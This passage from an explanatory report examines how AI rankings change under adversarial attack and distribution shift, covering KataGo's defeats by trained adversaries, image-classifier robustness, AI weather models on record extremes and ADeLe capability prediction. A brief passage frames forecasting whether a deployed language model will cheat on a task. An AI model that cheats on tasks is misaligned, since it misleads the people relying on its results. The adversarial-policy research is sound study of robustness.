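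A rating program would still rank the three players. If they met equally often, it would put the adversary first, since the adversary has the highest total score. With ten such amateurs, all equally strong, instead of one, KataGo would come first and the adversary last. The rating is a weighted average over opponents, and the weights depend on who is in the pool. KataGo would have a better record than the amateur against almost anyone, but it does not dominate the amateur, who does better against the adversary.

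A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's method from its games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the server. The expert also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone.

By contrast, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a handicap in a match against KataGo in July 2026. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin received two stones, worth about 17 points, in each of the first two games, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. The Korean journalist 권 reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (2026) that Shin then won the deciding game by 11.5 points. In ordinary play, KataGo is evidently still stronger than the best human.

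### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

1. **Practice positions.** They tested KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had both trained on such positions.
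2. **Repeated attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against the adversary, then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds.
3. **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. By their estimate, the resulting program reached top human level with 32,768 visits.

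The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. The original adversary no longer beat the defended KataGo networks, and after nine rounds of training the program beat all the earlier adversaries in its series. The researchers then trained new opponents against each defended program.

| Defended program | New opponent | Visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
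| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Another retrained adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language account.)

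The defences made attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, where the original KataGo had lost almost every game, the defended program nearly always beat the separately trained adversary. But at 512 visits, where such programs are normally superhuman, the adversary won 81% of games, though it was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program.

All the attacks in the table exploit the same general weakness. KataGo's developer confirmed this for two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. A person who understands one version can easily handle the others, but the programs seem to learn each version more or less separately. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network, which an opponent exploited to win 91% of games at 512 visits. Changing the type of network did not remove the main weakness, so they suspect the cause is self-play,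 since a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges.

These results are dated, since the newest network in the study is from May 2024. In August 2026, Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, reportedly said on a livestream that people can beat top programs by deliberately playing badly, even after giving them nine handicap stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His claim suggests that the method is well known among professionals, but it is not a test of a current program.

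Researchers have found a similar pattern in other games, where more or better training reduced the weakness without removing it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Opponents trained to exploit an early version of Solly won about 1 unit per round, and those trained against later versions won about 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways to train agents for a two-player game. Agents trained against a varied population of opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but an exploiter eventually beat agents trained by every method more than half the time.

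### Games shaped like spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect cycles like this to be rare among strong players. It describes a game as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. Players who try to lose are at the bottom. In the wide middle, many styles beat one another in cycles. Near the top, there are few styles, and the more skilful player usually wins.

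"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that there can be enormous cycles among strategies of middling skill. Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next. The proof constructs players who use their early moves to signal an identification number, then look up in a table which of them is supposed to win. Nobody would play like this, but the construction shows that the rules of Go allow cycles.

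The narrow top is a hypothesis, which they tested on samples of about 1,000 computer players per game. They found the mix of strategies that no single strategy in the sample could beat on average (a Nash equilibrium), grouped the strategies in that mix as the top cluster, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster means a lot of cycling, and the clusters were largest at middling skill. For Go, however, they used a board of only 3 by 3 points. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 games of Chinese chess from an online platform, with the most cycles at middling ratings.

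Wang and colleagues present KataGo's defeats as evidence against this picture, which implies that comparisons involving such a strong program should mostly be consistent. Their argument works against the simplest version, in which players fall into layers and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. Any cycle must lie within a single layer, so KataGo, the adversary and the amateur would all share one, and a player's layer would be a poor measure of skill.

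But Czarnecki and colleagues' theorem orders only whole clusters, so an individual from a lower cluster can beat one from a higher cluster. They also warn that training an agent to beat a chosen opponent can produce a strategy that beats that opponent but is otherwise very weak. The players in their Go sample used standard search methods and had no training of this kind. Cycles can be rare among players who are all trying to play well and still be easy to find by searching for them.

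KataGo's losses suggest that a program can be better than every human without being near the narrow top, where play is nearly perfect. Nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play. A defender of the hypothesis can say that KataGo was lower down than its rating suggested. This may well be right, but then we can't use the hypothesis to predict which programs are strong enough to be free of such cycles.

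### Average strength and worst-case strength

A player's average strength is its expected score against the opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case strength is its expected score against an opponent chosen to exploit it. These measures can rank players in opposite orders, even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose 60% of opponents always play scissors, 20% always play rock and 20% always play paper, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. A player who always chooses rock averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, while one who chooses at random averages 0. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the rock player scores −1 and the random player still averages 0.

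Protecting a program against the worst case can therefore lower its score against ordinary opponents. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for a version of chess in which players see only part of the board. Its designers aimed for play that is hard to exploit, and they acknowledge that it may do worse against weak players than a program built to exploit them.

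Game theorists measure this vulnerability as exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply to the others' strategies, averaged over the players. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in small games, but Go is too large for this. A trained adversary's results give only a lower bound on a program's exploitability, so a failed attack doesn't show that the program is safe.

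The worst case, taken literally, also does little to rank Go players, because nearly all of them lose to someone much better. Tseng and colleagues therefore ask how much computing power it takes to train a winning opponent, and whether the program makes losing mistakes that a human would avoid. By the second standard, amateurs can outrank KataGo in the ring positions, although they would lose almost every normal game against it.

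A tournament organiser setting handicaps and a player looking for a good practice partner both need to know a program's average strength. Elo ratings are a good measure of this if the opponents are similar to those who produced the ratings. A company that runs an automated trading system, one of Wang and colleagues' examples, needs to know its worst-case performance, because other traders can profit from the system's mistakes. With a copy of the system, they could search for those mistakes in private and exploit them only when doing so is profitable.

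A long record against ordinary opponents reveals little about whether a program is vulnerable to such an attack. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they trained a program to look for one.

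## Weather records and image classifiers outside their training range

KataGo lost to a program built only to beat it. But most environments change without anyone looking for an agent's weaknesses, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a town has its hottest July on record. The system that was best on familiar cases may or may not still be best after such a change. Researchers have studied this closely with weather models and with image classifiers, which are programs that label what a picture shows.

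### New photographs, nearly the same order

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, so the new tests should have been about as hard as the old ones. Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss equalled about five years of progress.

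The order of the models barely changed, as these five ImageNet models show:

| Model | Original rank | Original accuracy | New rank | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 1 | 82.9% | 3 | 72.2% |
| NASNet | 4 | 82.5% | 1 | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 21 | 78.3% | 21 | 67.0% |
| VGG-19 | 43 | 74.2% | 44 | 61.9% |
| AlexNet | 64 | 56.5% | 64 | 44.0% |

The only changes in rank of more than one place are at the top, between two models with the same new score. On ImageNet, a model's accuracy on the new test was about 1.11 times its accuracy on the old test, minus 20.2 points. A model with 80% on the old test would get 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 70% would get 57.5%, so the better model's lead grows slightly.

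The models' lower accuracy on the new images is more likely due to slightly harder photographs than to years of tuning on the same test images, which Recht and colleagues had suspected of inflating later models' scores. If tuning had inflated those scores, later models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, but they lost the least. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models regained their original accuracies almost exactly.

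The models cover a decade of research, and their original ImageNet scores range from 21% to 83%. As with language-model benchmarks, such a wide spread makes two rankings agree more than they would if the models had similar scores.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models in *Accuracy on the Line* to test whether models also keep their order under larger shifts. They plotted each model as a dot, with its accuracy on new cases of the kind it trained on along the horizontal axis and its accuracy on shifted cases along the vertical axis. If the dots form a rising line, the two rankings agree. If the line lies below the diagonal, the models are less accurate on the shifted cases.

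Both axes use the probit scale, which puts 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 97.7% at 2. This spreads out very accurate models and makes the trend straighter. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Familiar cases | Shifted cases | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | The new test set from 2019 | 219 | 0.996 |
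| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, neural networks and much simpler methods fell on the same line. Training a model for longer, or on more pictures of the same kind, only moved its dot along that line.

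Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on an idealised problem with two classes. Suppose a shift multiplies the difference between the classes by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and adds a random change unrelated to anything the models have learned. If each picture consists of very many numbers, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to the probit scale. With α/γ at 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to about 82% and one with 80% drops to 72%, so they keep their order. The formula can fail if someone chooses the change with knowledge of the models, which is roughly what KataGo's adversary learned to do.

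### Shifts that reverse the order

Two models can also swap ranks because they lie on different lines, even if each fits its line exactly. Miller and colleagues tested some models trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, and their results on the CIFAR-10 tests formed a second line, closer to the diagonal. If the accuracy of a model on the first line falls from 90% to 80%, and that of a model on the second falls from 86% to 83%, the first model is more accurate on familiar pictures but less accurate on new ones.

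In some datasets, there was no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. In Camelyon17, for example, models detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95%.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that models that do better on familiar data can do worse on unfamiliar data. They retrained the last layer of ten networks trained on Camelyon17, each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, the versions that did slightly better on familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. They found the same pattern, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

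Earlier studies could miss this because they pooled different networks and trained each for a fixed time. When Teney and colleagues plotted their own results that way, the downward slopes disappeared. Their finding means that the common practice of choosing whichever version does best on familiar data can discard the version that would do best after the shift.

The usual explanation is that some models rely on a shortcut. Suppose 95% of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. Classifier A uses only the background and scores 95%. Classifier B uses the animal's shape and scores 90% on any background. A's score equals the share of photographs with the usual background, so B leads once that share falls below 90%.

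Averages can hide such a reversal. In the set where 92% of the backgrounds are usual, A leads overall but gets all the remaining photographs wrong, while B gets 90% of them right. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard tests for similar groups and found some in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. These groups sometimes made up more than half of the shifted data. For example, MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

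Such groups are unsurprising, because if B is right about even five images that A gets wrong, B leads by 100% to 0% on those five. The size of the groups is better evidence than their existence, and so is the fact that some of them match a recognisable medical condition. A hospital could check such a group before choosing a model.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that most of the popular tests don't include shifts that make shortcuts harmful. In tests that do, the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data disappears. The older tests have also become more familiar to models. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that they were designed to differ from ImageNet and are less challenging for recent models, which learn from huge collections of web images.

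A harder background does not always change the order of classifiers. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) compares rankings on the hardest background pairing with rankings over all 64 label combinations. On two sets of images, 127 and 79 pairs of classifiers had a reliable order overall. The paper counted a reversal on the hardest pairing only if it was clearly larger than 0.02, and no pair met this strict test. One pair in each set appeared to change places, but by too little to count.

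### Record heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking weather is by definition outside the range that a place has experienced. Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations describing the atmosphere. AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather, usually without those equations.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared how well a physics-based model and several AI models forecast record-breaking weather. A journal published the study in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The physics-based model was HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, along with operational versions of the first two.

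The researchers divided the world into grid cells and counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it was more extreme than any in the same cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Over land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer separate weather events than records.

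The score was the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. Over all days, every AI model except Pangu-Weather beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes). All of them beat it on wind at nearly all lead times. On record heat, cold and wind, HRES beat every AI model at almost all lead times. The gap was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and smaller beyond five days. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

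Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the AI models' difficulty in extrapolating beyond their training data. The models forecast temperatures that were too low during heat records and too high during cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. It was as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. The equations in HRES still apply at temperatures a place has never reached, and its errors grew much less. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer told Carbon Brief that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

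Record-breaking weather in one place may resemble ordinary weather elsewhere. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions. So a local record is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar the weather is to a model trained on global data.

### Why minimising squared error understates extremes

A second explanation is how the AI models are trained. Developers commonly train them to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes. If a day is equally likely to reach 30°C or 40°C, a forecast of 35°C has a squared error of 25 either way, while a forecast of 40°C has a squared error of 0 or 100, which averages 50. The best forecast by this measure is therefore 35°C, which is 5 degrees too low if the day reaches 40°C.

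Two forecasters with identical information can therefore rank differently on ordinary days and record days. Suppose they both see a warning sign on 20 days out of 100. The temperature reaches 40°C on 10 of those days and on 4 of the 80 days without a warning. It reaches 30°C on all other days, and the old record is 36°C. One forecaster predicts 40°C after a warning and 30°C otherwise. The other predicts the mean.

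| | Committed forecast | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| On the 20 warning days | 40°C | 35°C |
| On the other 80 days | 30°C | 30.5°C |
| Average squared error, all 100 days | 14 | 8.8 |
| Average squared error, the 14 record days | 28.6 | 43.6 |

The mean forecast scores better than the committed forecaster's over all days but worse on record days. It never predicts a record, although it contains the same information as the committed forecast. Anyone who knew that "35°C" meant an even chance of 40°C could issue heat warnings on the same 20 days as the committed forecaster.

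Scoring only the record days rewards forecasters for predicting extremes, whether or not they expect them. A forecaster who predicted 40°C every day would get a perfect score on the record days but be wrong on the other 86. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran further checks. HRES still did better when they counted false alarms as well as missed records. It also did better when they scored only the cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, which avoids selecting days by their outcome. Its advantage therefore did not come simply from predicting records indiscriminately.

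### The same weather under three scoring rules

Zhang later joined a team that put the scoring rules themselves to the test. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a third AI model, Aurora, on the weather of 2022. They scored the same forecasts against the same observations in several ways:

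| Score for record events | Result |
|---|---|
| Squared error on days with a record | HRES generally best for heat, cold and wind at all lead times |
| Squared error weighted towards extremes, including false alarms | HRES much worse than every AI model at longer lead times; Aurora generally best |
| Score after recalibrating each model's forecasts | HRES no longer consistently ahead; Aurora best for heat at ten days |

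Nothing about the models or the weather differs between the rows. The order changes because the models make different kinds of mistakes, as their results for heat records show:

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for every 100 that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 |
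| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 |

For every 100 heat records, HRES missed 47 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed 73 and raised 11. A city that uses the forecasts as issued would do better with HRES if a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful to it as a false alarm, and better with Aurora otherwise.

The second rule in the comparison is also slanted, because it can penalise a false alarm more than a missed record. Suppose the old record is 36°C. A forecast of 34°C on a day that reaches 38°C gets a penalty of 4, but a forecast of 38°C on a day that reaches 34°C gets a penalty of 12. This suits cautious forecasters but not a heat-warning service, which would usually rather issue a false alarm than miss a deadly day. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the rule arguably favours models trained on squared error.

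*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates forecasts of pressure, temperature, wind and rain to try to separate the information in a forecast from how it is expressed. The method looks at what actually happened after each level of forecast, then replaces the forecast with the corresponding probabilities. After this correction, the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed between moderate extremes and records.

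These results weaken the extrapolation argument, because a model with a hard cap would give the same forecast for a record broken narrowly and one broken by a huge margin, and recalibration could not separate the two. But the recalibration uses the same outcomes it is tested on. A forecaster working in advance would have to learn it from past weather, which contains few events of this size.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

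Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that many earlier comparisons were between different kinds of forecast. An AI model trained on squared error estimates the mean of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES calculates one possible outcome. They therefore compared systems that produce a set of possible forecasts, from which a user can estimate the chance of a record.

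The physics-based system was the European Centre's ensemble, which runs its model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. The AI systems were Google's WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. The fourth system was the European ensemble with a standard statistical correction learned from its forecasts for 2018 and 2019. The test covered forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead.

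They scored forecasts of whether a record would occur using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 30% and says so can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while saying either 60% or 0% gives an expected score of 0.30. The Brier score therefore rewards honest probabilities, unlike a score calculated only from record days.

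| | European ensemble | Corrected ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over the ensemble, all temperatures, three days ahead | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Share of records hotter than every forecast in the set | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The order is the same in the first two rows, so the best system on ordinary temperatures was also the best on record heat. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to have similar difficulties with records because they learn from the same historical data. For heat, at least, these models did no worse than the physics-based ensemble.

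A simple statistical correction removed most of the ensemble's complete misses, but it did not close the gap in the Brier score.

Wessel and colleagues use HRES to explain the earlier result. On record days, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of the European ensemble more than 80% of the time, which they attribute to a single run not being pulled towards the mean. That is probably only part of the reason, because a run picked at random from a well-calibrated ensemble would be above the average about half the time, even on record days. HRES must also have been warmer than the ensemble in general, or had better information about those days.

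The ranking also depended on which reconstruction of the weather was treated as the truth. Forecasters usually check global forecasts against a gridded reconstruction, and two are common. One comes from the European Centre's operational model, and the other is an older reconstruction called ERA5. For 2022, the first contains 795,818 cases of record heat and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The AI systems clearly did better than the physics-based ensemble when checked against the first. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times.

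Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI system had trained on directly. WeatherNext 2 improved on the ensemble's Brier score for record-breaking weather by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16%. This is good evidence that the AI systems' lead did not come only from skill at reproducing one reconstruction of past weather.

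The study covers only one year and one variable, temperature. Temperature varies smoothly from place to place, so it is easier to forecast and score than a storm's peak winds or extreme rain. The European Centre has also increased its ensemble's resolution since 2022. For cold and wind records, the main evidence still comes from models that issue one forecast at a time, and which of those models ranks first depends on the scoring rule.

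The result also doesn't show that AI models can extrapolate without limit. The Brier score counts a record broken by a tenth of a degree the same as one broken by five degrees, and the earlier study found the largest AI errors when the margin was large. Wessel and colleagues accept that such limits may exist. They suggest removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the models, and testing how well they forecast those events.

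## Forecasting performance and conduct in untested deployments

A company often has to choose a language model for a new job before anyone has tried the model in that job. It may want to forecast the model's performance, meaning how well it will do the job, and its conduct, meaning what it will tend to do along the way, such as cheating on a task or ignoring a problem outside its instructions. A model that can do a job safely may still not do so, so evidence about performance is only partly useful for forecasting conduct.

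### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels) is a method for predicting whether a language model will answer a particular question correctly, even if the question comes from a test that nobody has given the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, applied it to 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. It has five steps:

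1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rates each question on 18 scales of demand, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person.
2. The model under study answers all the questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot the model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demand more of something else. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time.
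4. A separate program learns from the model's results how the ratings relate to success. It also gets a 19th number, for how hard the answer is to guess.
5. For a new question, GPT-4o supplies the ratings and the program returns a probability of success.

One small DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model gets 90.5% of GSM8K right. It gets 13.3% right on a set of hard olympiad problems, which have demands of about 4 or 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than an easier olympiad set, but the model does slightly worse on it (59.1% against 61.8%) because GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

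An ability measured this way doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, and it depends much less on the mix of questions than an average score does. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe a large Llama model with an ability of 4.3 in natural science and an average score of 62% on the questions used to estimate it. If testers repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the average would drop below 40% but the ability would stay at 4.3. Measuring ability this way removes one of the arbitrary choices behind an index, though the results still depend on the rating instructions, the prompts and the scoring.

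### How well the ratings predict

Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of the predictions with a statistic called AUROC. It is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

To imitate unfamiliar work, the researchers hid whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks, from the predictors during training. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

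| Predictor | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings (ADeLe) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The fine-tuned language model matches ADeLe on familiar tasks but does worse on unfamiliar ones, where the word-based predictor does slightly worse than guessing. Both can learn to rely on clues that work only in the tests they learned from, much as an image classifier may rely on grass to recognise cows. An average score can't separate easy questions from hard ones, because it gives every question the same chance of being answered correctly.

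ADeLe's accuracy also falls on new benchmarks, from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of questions too hard for the best models and partly to gaps in coverage. Eighteen scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion combinations, and 16,108 questions can cover only a tiny share of them. A question that combines specialised law with a long calculation may therefore be unlike any the predictor was trained on, even if the training questions included each demand separately. Zhou and colleagues expect that a better spread of questions would raise accuracy on new tests to the level on familiar ones, but this is still a hypothesis.

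The scales cover only text, and few of the questions require a model to act over many steps. The study includes no models from after early 2025. ADeLe's success is therefore good evidence that people can predict how a model will answer unfamiliar exam questions, but much weaker evidence that they can predict what an agent will do when it works for hours with software tools.

### What a single index could predict

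In a later commentary, the ADeLe Team criticises the Epoch Capabilities Index for having only one dimension and for depending on which models and benchmarks it includes. The team also points out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that all models of a generation have or all lack, because it doesn't explain any differences between them. Such an ability may still determine whether any of them can do a new job.

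Predicting a score with Epoch's formula requires the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which nobody can estimate until several models have taken the benchmark. Before then, the index can only rank the models. The ranking is still useful because benchmarks from different fields mostly put models in the same order, and an index built from many benchmarks should predict the order on a new one somewhat better than any single benchmark would.

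ADeLe can predict performance on a new test before any model has taken it, and can also predict when two models' ranking will reverse. Suppose model A has an ability of 5 in knowledge and 3 in reasoning, while model B has 4 in both. Averaging the two abilities would give both models a score of 4, but ADeLe would predict that A does better on a task with a knowledge demand of 4.5 and a reasoning demand of 1, and that B does better on a task with a knowledge demand of 2 and a reasoning demand of 3.5.

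So far, this advantage is clearer in principle than in the results. The AUROC measures how well ADeLe separates one model's successes from its failures, not how well it picks the better of two models. On new benchmarks, ADeLe's predicted probabilities were also off by about 4 percentage points on average, so it could not reliably order two models with similar scores. Zhou and colleagues accept that average scores carry over to some extent for selecting a system. A buyer could reasonably use an index to choose one model for varied work, but would need something like ADeLe to find out which jobs not to give it.

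### Why a general agent must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough variety of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, meaning information about how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state. If so, one body of knowledge would serve many tasks. That would fit the "deep" explanation of why benchmark scores rise together, and it may seem to support broader forecasts.

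The theorem has three conditions:

- **The environment** has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state completely, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that never change.
- **The goals** are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and either-or combinations of such sequences.
- **The agent** reaches each of these goals with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. A δ of 0 means that it is perfect.

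Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Then an observer who sees only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In a simplified example, a robot can pull a lever that sometimes opens a door. An observer lets it choose between two goals: over 50 pulls, the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely. The observer repeats the offer with different values of k. If the robot's choice changes at about k = 35, the observer can infer that the door opens on roughly 70% of pulls, without inspecting the robot's workings.

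With P at 0.5 and goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate. With goals of up to 5,001 steps, a perfect agent's error is at most 0.01. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's third condition, but the models recovered from their choices were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, though the recovered model is then less accurate.

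The theorem supports some expectations about untested goals in the same environment. The proof assumes that the agent is competent at only about n well-chosen goals, and the knowledge those goals require would in principle be enough for any other goal there. But the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain this information, not that the agent uses it to plan, so the agent could still fail at a goal it has the knowledge to reach.

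Success in one environment gives much less reason to expect success in a different one, where the probabilities may have changed. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. Suppose a warning light and the pressure in a pipe always change together. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing which one causes the other. If a technician then disconnects the light, the agent needs to know whether the pressure will still change, but it has no evidence about this from its experience.

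Rare events are another gap. If a transition has a true probability of 0.001, a perfect agent with 51-step goals may misjudge that probability by up to 0.006, so it could treat the event as impossible and still meet the conditions. Two agents could meet the conditions equally well but know about different rare events, and their ranking in a new environment would then depend on which of those events became common there. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model.

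To apply the theorem to a real deployment, someone would also have to establish first that the agent reliably reaches its goals there, which is what they were trying to forecast.

### One model's preferences in five contexts

Researchers often start with a model's preferences when forecasting its conduct. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether five language models keep the same preferences across different kinds of writing. The models chose between two outcomes at a time while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The 50 outcomes included deaths prevented in various regions, sums of money gained or owed, animals saved, and changes to the AI itself. Each model made 122,500 choices, which the researchers used to rank the outcomes in each context.

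On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed preference rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, even though the average rank correlation between two contexts was high, at 0.96.

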